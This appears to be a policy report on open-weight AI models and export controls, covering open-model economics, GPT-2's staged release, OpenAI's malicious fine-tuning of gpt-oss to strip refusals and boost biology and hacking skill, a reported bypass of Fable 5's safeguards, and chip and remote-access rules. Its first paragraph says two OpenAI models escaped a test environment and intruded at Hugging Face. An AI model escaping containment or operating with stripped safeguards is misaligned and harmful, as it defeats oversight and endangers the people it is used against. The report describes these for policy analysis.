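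An organisation investigating a company's models also has reason not to rely on that company for its tools. The intruders at Hugging Face in July, for example, were two OpenAI models that had escaped from their test environment, according to Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*.

Some safety research also needs the weights. Interpretability researchers, for example, study the numbers inside a model to explain its behaviour, which they can't do through an ordinary hosted service. NTIA cites commenters who argued that open weights let many more people do this work than large laboratories employ. A developer could instead share its weights only with selected researchers, but it would then choose who examines its work.

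### Putting a value on open models

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, a 2025 working paper by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, gives the best-known estimate of how much open models could save. It uses data from May to September 2025 from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many competing models. Closed models accounted for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, according to ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors*.

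Conffab's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* reports that open models reached about 90% of the performance of closed models at release and cost 87% less to run. They are cheap because any company can host a published model, which pushes the price down towards the cost of computing, according to Nagle and Yue, two economists quoted by MIT Sloan. They calculated that if customers switched wherever an open model was both better and cheaper, average spending would fall by more than 70%, saving the global AI economy about $25 billion a year.

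That probably overstates what society would gain. A model that does better on a benchmark may do worse at a company's actual work, and moving to it takes staff time. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so the result may not hold for the whole market. Much of the saving would also be a transfer from AI companies to their customers. If closed developers lost that much revenue, they would have less to spend on new models, including the ones that some open developers distil. Nagle is also, as TFiR notes, chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

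The estimate is also out of date. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, reports that in a later snapshot of OpenRouter, open models produced 69.1% of the text that could be traced to either an open or a closed model. Developers on that service seem to have already made much of the saving.

A developer deciding whether to publish one model's weights needs to estimate how much benefit and misuse that would add beyond the best open model people can already use. If the new model is slightly better than GLM-5.3 at programming, publishing its weights may add a small fraction of the $25 billion in benefit, and little misuse. The first capable open model in a field could add much more of both.

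### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI faced this decision in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible English. OpenAI worried that people would use the full version for fake news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing, so it published a small version first and then larger ones.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version published | Days since the announcement |
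|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million parameters | 0 |
| May | 355 million | About 80 |
| August 20 | 774 million | 187 |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | 264 |

OpenAI used the time between the stages of GPT-2's release to study the model with outside researchers and watch for misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues describe the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave text from the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest, so the last stage added little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest version's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. It found people discussing GPT-2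 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had misused it.

Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, perhaps for publicity, and had kept academics from checking its claims. They also doubted that the delay could work. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own model of the same size, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of computing.

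OpenAI defended staged release as a useful trial for more dangerous models. Its monitoring can't settle the argument, because forums would probably have been quiet whether the delay worked or there was never much danger. The critics look right about GPT-2 itself, which was very weak by later standards. But the procedure was sensible, since each stage gave OpenAI some evidence before the next. The main limitation was that every stage made weights public, so OpenAI could have stopped early but couldn't have withdrawn what it had already released.

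### Attacking gpt-oss before its release

OpenAI next published a language model's weights in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss in two sizes. This time it first tried to find out what an attacker could turn the model into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI describe the method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

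They first trained the larger model to stop refusing harmful requests, then made it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag problems in a programming environment. Finally, they compared the altered models with OpenAI's closed model o3 and the best open models of the time.

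The altered gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. But Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and that DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that publishing the weights might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but would not advance them substantially, and this contributed to its decision to publish.

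OpenAI's attempt to train a dangerous version of its model was a much better test than checking whether the unaltered model refuses, since an attacker would remove the refusals first. Few attackers in 2025 had training tools as good as OpenAI's, so the researchers' failure to produce a very dangerous model was fairly reassuring.

The test still measured only how well the model did on questions and exercises, so it couldn't show whether anyone would succeed in a real laboratory or against a defended network. It also covered only methods available in August 2025. Anyone with a copy of gpt-oss can keep altering it with better training data, better software around the model and help from newer models.

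The comparison with other open models showed that gpt-oss would add little to them, but those models might already have been too dangerous. Developers could also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the open models of early 2025, so that small increases don't add up unnoticed.

OpenAI ran these tests voluntarily. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous to open, with hardly any evaluation. Their example is Meta, which released its most advanced series of open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

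### Choices between hosting and publication

An intermediate option is to build safeguards into the weights before publishing them. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did with some hazardous biology for gpt-oss, and can train the model to refuse. Leaving data out works best for specialised knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. It is less effective at preventing hacking, because a model that writes and repairs software well already has most of the skills needed to attack software. Licence terms add very little protection. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's terms banned military use, but Chinese military researchers reportedly used its models anyway.

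A developer can also offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. In a comment that NTIA quotes, Anthony Barrett proposed publishing the weights only after a long enough period of controlled access without substantial harm. During that period, the developer can learn what people try to do with the model. It would learn less about what they could do after removing the safeguards, so it would still need a test like the one for gpt-oss.

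How much a delay achieves depends on its length. The eleven days before Kimi K3's weights came out and the two weeks before GLM-5.3's were enough for some testing, but not for volunteers to patch much software. If a developer waited until other open models had caught up, which would take four to seven months by the British estimate for cyber, publication would add far less to misuse. Customers who can't use a hosted service would have to wait just as long, and the release would be less useful to them because other open models would already have similar capabilities.

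The developer can also publish its weaker models and host its stronger ones. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Alibaba has published most of its Qwen family but sells Qwen 3 Max only as a service. A developer may adopt such a policy for commercial reasons and still slow the spread of the strongest capabilities. Özcan and colleagues want a stricter policy, under which a model moves to a more open tier only when there is credible evidence that its developer has dealt with the risks.

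The tiers should be based on specific dangerous abilities, because model size is a poor proxy for them. US officials had used a threshold of 10 billion parameters to define the models that concerned them most, but NTIA notes that people use open models well below that size to make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. A small model trained on virus data could also fall below the threshold.

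### How removable safeguards deter casual misuse

A safeguard can still prevent some misuse even if anyone with a few thousand dollars can remove it, because many people who would misuse a model are not prepared to spend that money or learn how to fine-tune. Someone who asks an open model for help on impulse, out of anger or curiosity, may give up when it refuses. A teenager who wants to break into a school's network is less likely to remove the safeguard than a criminal group with a budget.

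Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people would use an open model in an attack if it answered their requests, and that 5% of them would bother to remove a safeguard. The safeguard then stops 950 people, or 95% of the attempts. The other 50 are likely to be the most capable, so the safeguard probably prevents less than 95% of the harm.

The deterrent also weakens over time, because once one person does the work and posts a version that never refuses, everyone else only has to find and download it. Hosting sites can slow this by taking such copies down.

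None of this helps if the safeguard was poor, as GLM-5.3's was. There is also little direct evidence of how many people a refusal permanently discourages. The argument justifies including safeguards, which are a small burden on the developer, but a developer shouldn't count on them when deciding whether to publish a model that could help with a very serious attack.

### Monitoring before restricting

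In July 2024 NTIA advised the US government to leave open weights unrestricted for now and monitor the risks. Monitoring would give officials time to hire experts and learn to evaluate models while the public kept the benefits. NTIA acknowledged that this would cost the government money and burden smaller companies. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes a January 2025 notice in which the Commerce Department took a similar view, writing that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks".

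Both judgements were explicitly about the models of the time. Monitoring makes sense while open models are far from dangerous, because a warning can then influence the next release. It works poorly for a model that is already dangerous, since officials can't recall it after release. GLM-5.3 may have been such a model in cybersecurity.

However, restricting American developers would not have stopped that release. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models are now Chinese, and wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority so that users have an alternative. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models, also favours American open weights. Its open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, emphasises that customers can control their data and avoid being locked in to one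 provider, though it concedes that developers cannot control weights after release. An American alternative would reduce reliance on China, but attackers could still use whichever model suited them best.

### Dependence on Chinese models

The two House committees worry about that reliance as well as about attacks. They compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 congressional warning because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees think the models could be harder to remove, since a company can download, adapt and rename one, then build it into a product without saying where it came from.

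The comparison is only partly convincing, because no one in Beijing can switch off a copy that runs on an American company's own machines. The company depends on China mainly for the next version, and it may be able to move to another open model if that version never comes or costs too much. The committees have better evidence on the second point, because some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They also warn that a model may have hidden faults that ordinary tests miss. They first recommend building an American alternative and finding out which models organisations are running.

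Other countries have fewer options. Lawfare compares open weights with the subsidised telecoms equipment that China supplied to Ethiopia, which took years to regain its bargaining position. In Europe, the Centre for Future Generations warns in *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* that adopting Chinese models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". The French company Mistral is one alternative, and consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that national projects in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland have built on its models. The same article quotes an assessment that a Meta model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form, so governments that relied on Meta may have to look elsewhere.

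### Openness and control in China

These countries also depend on Beijing continuing to allow publication. In a speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged countries to "encourage open source and openness" and to "ensure security and controllability". Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that many listeners heard only the first part, and that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, because the state already watches online communication closely, but thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could.

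China has practical reasons to keep publishing model weights. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder told investors China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere help improve the models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them. It also wins customers who would not trust a service hosted by a Chinese company. A manager at Z.ai said the company had to be open to enter the American market because people there "just don't accept your API", meaning its hosted service.

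Some Chinese scholars want a tiered system. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers would only have to register basic open models, frontier models would need a security assessment, and the technology most important to national security would mostly stay closed.

The government moved partway towards this in October, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Foreigners could still use hosted Chinese models freely. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would exempt technology already in the public domain and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The strictest category would include core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). *China won’t stop its AI from going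 global* (2026) reports that, within a week of the proposal, a state-affiliated account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release their models openly and license them abroad.

*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a response to the draft from the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), considers what it could mean for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI on its own terms. It calls the draft a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) gives a calmer reading, in which the government still allows open releases while making clear that it can stop them. The early registrations fit the second reading, though they may be weak evidence of how officials would treat a much stronger model. Because published technology is exempt, countries that want to protect themselves can keep copies of the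 models they use now, but they would have no claim on future ones.

### What a ban would involve

American officials and commentators have also discussed banning some open models. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers ask in *Where the Weight Lies* (2026) whether anyone could implement such a ban and how it would affect digital sovereignty. The answers depend on what the ban covers.

Banning American developers from publishing weights would be the simplest restriction, because few of them can train a leading model, but it would remove the American alternatives and leave the strongest Chinese models available. The courts might also object, since it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

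A ban on distributing Chinese models could make American hosting sites take them down, which would mainly stop casual users. A ban on using them in business would affect more of the economy, but inspectors would have to recognise altered and renamed models. This second ban could reduce the dependence that worries the House committees, but it would do much less about misuse because attackers would ignore it.

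## Using export controls, and what they have cost

Export controls restrict what leaves the United States, unlike a ban on Chinese models, which would apply to imports. The government has used export controls on encryption software, satellites, chips and, for 18 days in June 2026, two Claude models.

### How a control works

Cremean (2026) describes export controls as federal regulations on the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls on dual-use products under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

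A company that wants to export an item first checks whether it is on a control list, where each entry describes a kind of item, often by its technical performance. It then checks the destination, since a chip that can go freely to one country may need a licence for another, and considers who will use the item and for what. BIS can require a licence even for an unlisted item if, for example, it might end up with Chinese or Russian military intelligence. If a sale needs a licence, the company applies to BIS, which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

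Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign national who is not a lawful permanent resident can count as an export, even inside the United States. For example, if such an engineer from India reads controlled source code in a California office, the law treats this as an export to India. AI companies have to take the rule seriously because they employ many foreign researchers.

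BIS usually creates a control by publishing a rule. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular transaction now needs a licence, with immediate effect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before announcing a wider restriction.

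### Chips, weights and remote access

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and each chip has to physically pass through customs to reach a foreign buyer. A model's weights are a file, so one leaked copy can be copied for anyone. Remote access gives the customer only a model's answers or the use of someone else's chips.

| What the government controls | What a foreign user gets | What evasion takes | What officials can do afterwards |
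|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Hardware | Smuggling or a front company, for each shipment | Stop later shipments |
| Weights | The whole model | One leak or theft | Almost nothing |
| Access to a hosted model | Answers | A false identity or a reseller | Order the provider to close accounts |
| Rented computing power | Time on chips in a data centre | A subsidiary that hides its parent company | Order the data centre to end the contract |

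Remote access is the easiest to cut off, but it fits poorly into a law about things that leave the country. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. Nor did BIS count it as an export when foreign users ran software on an American server, if they couldn't download it. So for years, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could rent one in a third country.

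### Encryption in the 1990s

Until late 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could easily export software only if it used short keys, typically 40 bits, so browser makers sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found the key to a test message in eight days using idle computers. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, solved a similar challenge in three and a half hours.

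Foreign customers also had alternatives. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of the products used strong encryption. The government dropped most of its export limits in January 2000. The limits may still have helped American intelligence agencies for a while, since most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser, but there is no public measure of that benefit.

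Many websites kept supporting the weak modes for the sake of old software long after the limits had ended. In March 2015, researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack that could push a modern browser and website into using an export-grade key even though both supported much stronger ones. About 37% of secure websites with valid certificates were vulnerable. Cracking one of the keys took hours and cost roughly $100 in rented computing. Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described Logjam, a related attack on another export-grade mode. It affected 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular web domains.

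The limits thus put Americans at risk 15 years after they had stopped serving any purpose. This need not happen with hosted AI models, because a provider can retire a weakened version for everyone on the same day. The danger is greater if a government requires a weakness in software that other people build into their own products.

### Satellites and lost customers

Congress tightened the rules on satellites after concluding that American companies investigating failed launches had helped China improve its rockets. From March 1999 the State Department controlled commercial communications satellites as munitions. Even a technical discussion with a foreign customer could then require approval. European manufacturers responded by offering satellites without controlled American parts, and China launched some of them.

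The American share of the satellite market fell, though estimates for manufacturing and exports differ. Zelnio, writing in *The Space Review* in 2006, put the US share of commercial satellite manufacturing at an average of 83% before 1999 and 50% afterwards. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, reported in 2012 that the US share of satellite exports had fallen from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. It blamed the controls for $21 billion in lost revenue between 1999 and 2009.

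People disagree about how much of this the controls caused. The association's comparison starts four years before the rule changed. Demand for communications satellites also slumped after the dot-com crash, and European manufacturers were merging and improving, so American companies would probably have lost some of their lead even without the controls.

The controls may have protected knowledge useful for missiles, but they did not stop China from getting communications satellites. It bought some from Europe and built others, and by 2008 it had built and launched satellites for Nigeria and Venezuela. The US government moved most commercial satellites back to the more flexible Commerce list in November 2014, more than 15 years after removing them. By then, companies that had lost a customer in 2000 had little reason to expect that customer to return.

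### Chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with each other very quickly. Nvidia then made the H800, which was about as fast as its leading chip but exchanged data more slowly. BIS restricted the H800 too a year later, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. But in August 2025 the administration agreed to allow H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

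*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of what such controls cost suppliers. When the US government put Chinese companies under export controls, their American suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value relative to what the wider market would predict. The suppliers' profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. They ended relationships even with Chinese customers that the government had not targeted, and the paper found no sign that they moved their supply chains home or to friendly countries.

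The study covers controls on many kinds of technology, so the $130 billion does not measure the cost of the 2022 chip rules alone. A fall in market value also reflects what investors expect to happen, and some of the loss is a transfer to foreign companies that make the sales instead. Still, the spillover to customers the controls did not target suggests that counting only the banned sales would understate the cost.

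Evidence about the benefit of the controls is less direct. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. This suggests that the controls reduce Chinese developers' computing power. They haven't kept Chinese models far behind, since the British estimate put the best open ones 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, published in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule.

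Nobody can observe how large the gap would be without the controls. Chinese developers may have stayed close partly by distilling American models, and a shortage of chips may have pushed them to use computing more efficiently. Some writers in Lawfare call it a fallacy that denying rivals access keeps the United States ahead. The evidence so far fits the narrower claim that chip controls limit how many large models China can train and how many people it can serve, but do less to stop a well-run Chinese company from matching a particular American model some months later.

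Smuggling weakens the controls too. In a 2025 report for the think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, through which some chips may have reached China.

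### The November 2026 rule

On November 19, 2026, BIS introduced a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

The rule restricts rented computing by controlling the chips used to provide it. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and companies whose ultimate parent is based there. A Chinese firm therefore can't escape the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days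 to get a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 counts as about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of them in one data centre or several linked ones, and customers below it can keep renting. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek reported using for V3 would be about 2.7 times the limit.

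BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting requirements. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore have to wait for a licence to serve a Malaysian hospital, while an American competitor in the same city does not. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effects, and BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

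### The AI Diffusion Rule and model weights

The November rule also formally removed the only entry for model weights that BIS had ever put on its control list. The Biden administration created the entry in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule, which also set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls* summarises the rule as restricting model weights above a certain size and excluding open-weight models. BIS measured size by training compute and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. BIS also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one.

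The limit therefore rose whenever somebody published a stronger model, so exporters would not have needed licences for capabilities that anyone could download. This was a sensible way to account for marginal risk. But the exclusion of published weights also created an odd incentive, because a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign laboratory could have avoided the requirement by publishing them. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that the exclusion left most open development outside the controls.

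The weights control had no practical effect because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The administration did not replace the entry for weights, so when officials became worried about a particular model a year later, they had no standing control to apply.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, ten days after an executive order on voluntary cooperation over new models, it received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it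 switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and by that evening the company had received only verbal evidence. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, then gave the government's side in public, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He also said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

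Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with Amazon and the government. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the software flaws that Fable 5 had identified. The report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Every weaker model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce that demonstration.

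If that is right, the bypass added almost nothing to the risk of misuse, and a control on an American model could not have kept the ability from China, since a Chinese model already had it. Officials could still reasonably have feared that the next bypass would unlock more, and Anthropic was judging its own product. But Anthropic says that CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the order, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

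Suspicion about motives made the dispute harder to judge. In February the president had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other companies' comparable models. But Anthropic had itself described Mythos as too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it.

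On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). It did not cover Fable 5. The exemption reached more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). For a few days, vetted users could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while Fable 5, the public version, was unavailable. That weekend OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also available only to a small approved group (Steptoe, *The Weekly Inference*). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

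### Legal objections to the order

Commerce relied on two provisions. One lets it place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Critics mostly object to the idea that using a hosted model is an export. The user types a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review points out that BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. Mayer Brown adds that the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress that the House passed in January, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacked it.

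The government could answer that people can copy a hosted model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this with a lot of work, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with a model one.

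The order also covered far more people than its stated ground, a provision about the military intelligence services of a few countries. That provision can hardly explain a ban that applied to, for example, a nurse in Britain. Mayer Brown calls the worldwide scope unprecedented, though it accepts that public information about the models gave officials a factual basis for fearing military use. Commerce also did not identify which controlled items the models would help anyone develop or use.

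Some lawyers find the government's position more plausible. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a dual-use model is exactly the kind of thing they are meant to control. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers, such as those that help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled information. That theory would support a control on dangerous answers much better than a ban on all use by foreigners.

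Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software company, sued on June 23, arguing that no existing control category covers access to a cloud-hosted model (TechRadar, *'Way out of line'*). The case ended after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, which represented Legion. No court settled the question, so the government could try the same approach again.

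### What the shutdown cost customers

Legion lost access because it had developers working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion's claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Legion made this claim as a litigant, about losing a product it had been able to use for three days. Anthropic later listed the order as a business risk when it prepared to sell shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) mentions possible damage to Anthropic's reputation but gives no figure for lost sales.

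Better measurements exist of what customers lost after the shutdown ended. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It admitted that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and send them to Opus 4.8. Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, ran its software engineering benchmark on Fable 5 before and after. The June scores come from Mercor's *Best AI models for coding & software engineering work* (2026) and its analysis of the relaunch, and the later scores come from its *Fable 5 is back*.

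| Tasks completed at the first attempt | June | After the relaunch |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| Integration (making software systems work together) | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Observability (debugging from a running system's records) | 69.7% | 50.3% |

Nearly all the loss came from debugging. This makes sense because looking for the cause of a crash is much the same work as looking for a flaw to exploit. Mercor found almost no change on professional tasks outside software. The June score has a margin of error of 6.2 points, so the true drop could be a good deal smaller or larger than 10.7 points. Fable 5 still beat Opus 4.8, which scored 45.3%.

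These scores allow a rough comparison between the shutdown and the new classifier. If a software developer's benefit from a model is proportional to its score, a developer who switched to Opus 4.8 during the shutdown lost about 31% of Fable 5's benefit for 19 days, or 1.6% of a year's benefit. After the relaunch, the developer lost about 16% for as long as the classifier stayed the same. At that rate, the total loss from the classifier would have exceeded the loss from the shutdown after about five weeks.

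Real customers do a wider mix of work than the benchmark covers, so many would have lost less. But the calculation shows why losses should be counted past the end of an order. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), it was September before Anthropic announced an update that would give some users roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. By then some customers were looking for alternatives. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between competing models, told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Perla's business benefits when customers use several models, so his account is only weak evidence of a lasting loss.

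The order could also have seriously affected staff if it had lasted. Rozenshtein observes that a control on the weights might have kept foreign researchers at Anthropic from working on the problem the government wanted fixed. Biology may have a similar conflict. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue that rules intended to prevent bioweapons may be making them more likely.

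Some critics of the order accepted government control in principle. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), a statement from a group that helped draft an open letter against the order, accepts that states may regulate their companies and asks for a more transparent process. Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a clear law. A narrower order would have done much less harm. For instance, Commerce could have required a licence only for users in the few countries its legal ground concerned, or given Anthropic a week to set up nationality checks. Location is easier to check than nationality, though people can disguise it. A week's delay would have left the suspected weakness open.

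### After the weights are public

An order like the one in June can't work on a published model, and American export regulations mostly exempt technology that is already public. A government could require hosting sites to check everyone who downloads a model, but according to another article in Just Security, this would destroy open access, might not reduce foreign risks and would do little about misuse at home.

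Export controls can still restrict the other things a user needs. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can work at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate, since a large model is useless to someone who can't run it. Governments can also restrict expert help. American rules already limit what US citizens and companies may do to support foreign military intelligence, which can include helping to adapt a model that anyone may download. In biology, governments can control laboratory equipment and dangerous samples.

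Officials have also considered the companies that host Chinese models. Lawfare reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table". It also reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

Chip controls also limit training much better than they limit use. Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators for running Kimi K3. If each were as fast as an H100, a Chinese company could rent enough to run 11 copies and still stay below the limit in the November rule. Eleven copies would be far too few to serve millions of users, but a small group planning a cyberattack may need only one.

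## Deciding who gets access and when a restriction ends

The June 12 export order sorted users by nationality, which Anthropic had no quick way to check. Trusted-access programmes instead sort them by identity and purpose. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI was shifting its focus from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses their most sensitive capabilities, and that it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. At the time, Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. By late 2026 the two companies' cyber programmes looked much more alike.

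### Admission to the cyber programmes

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as responding to attacks and analysing malicious software. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks and writing exploits. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue for everyday defence and Red for advanced security assessments. Its most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval on top of Red.

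| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tier open to individuals | Defense Access | Blue |
| Tiers for organisations only | Red Team (up to 75 users), Specialized (up to 25) | Red |
| Newest models with lighter safeguards | All tiers | Red only |
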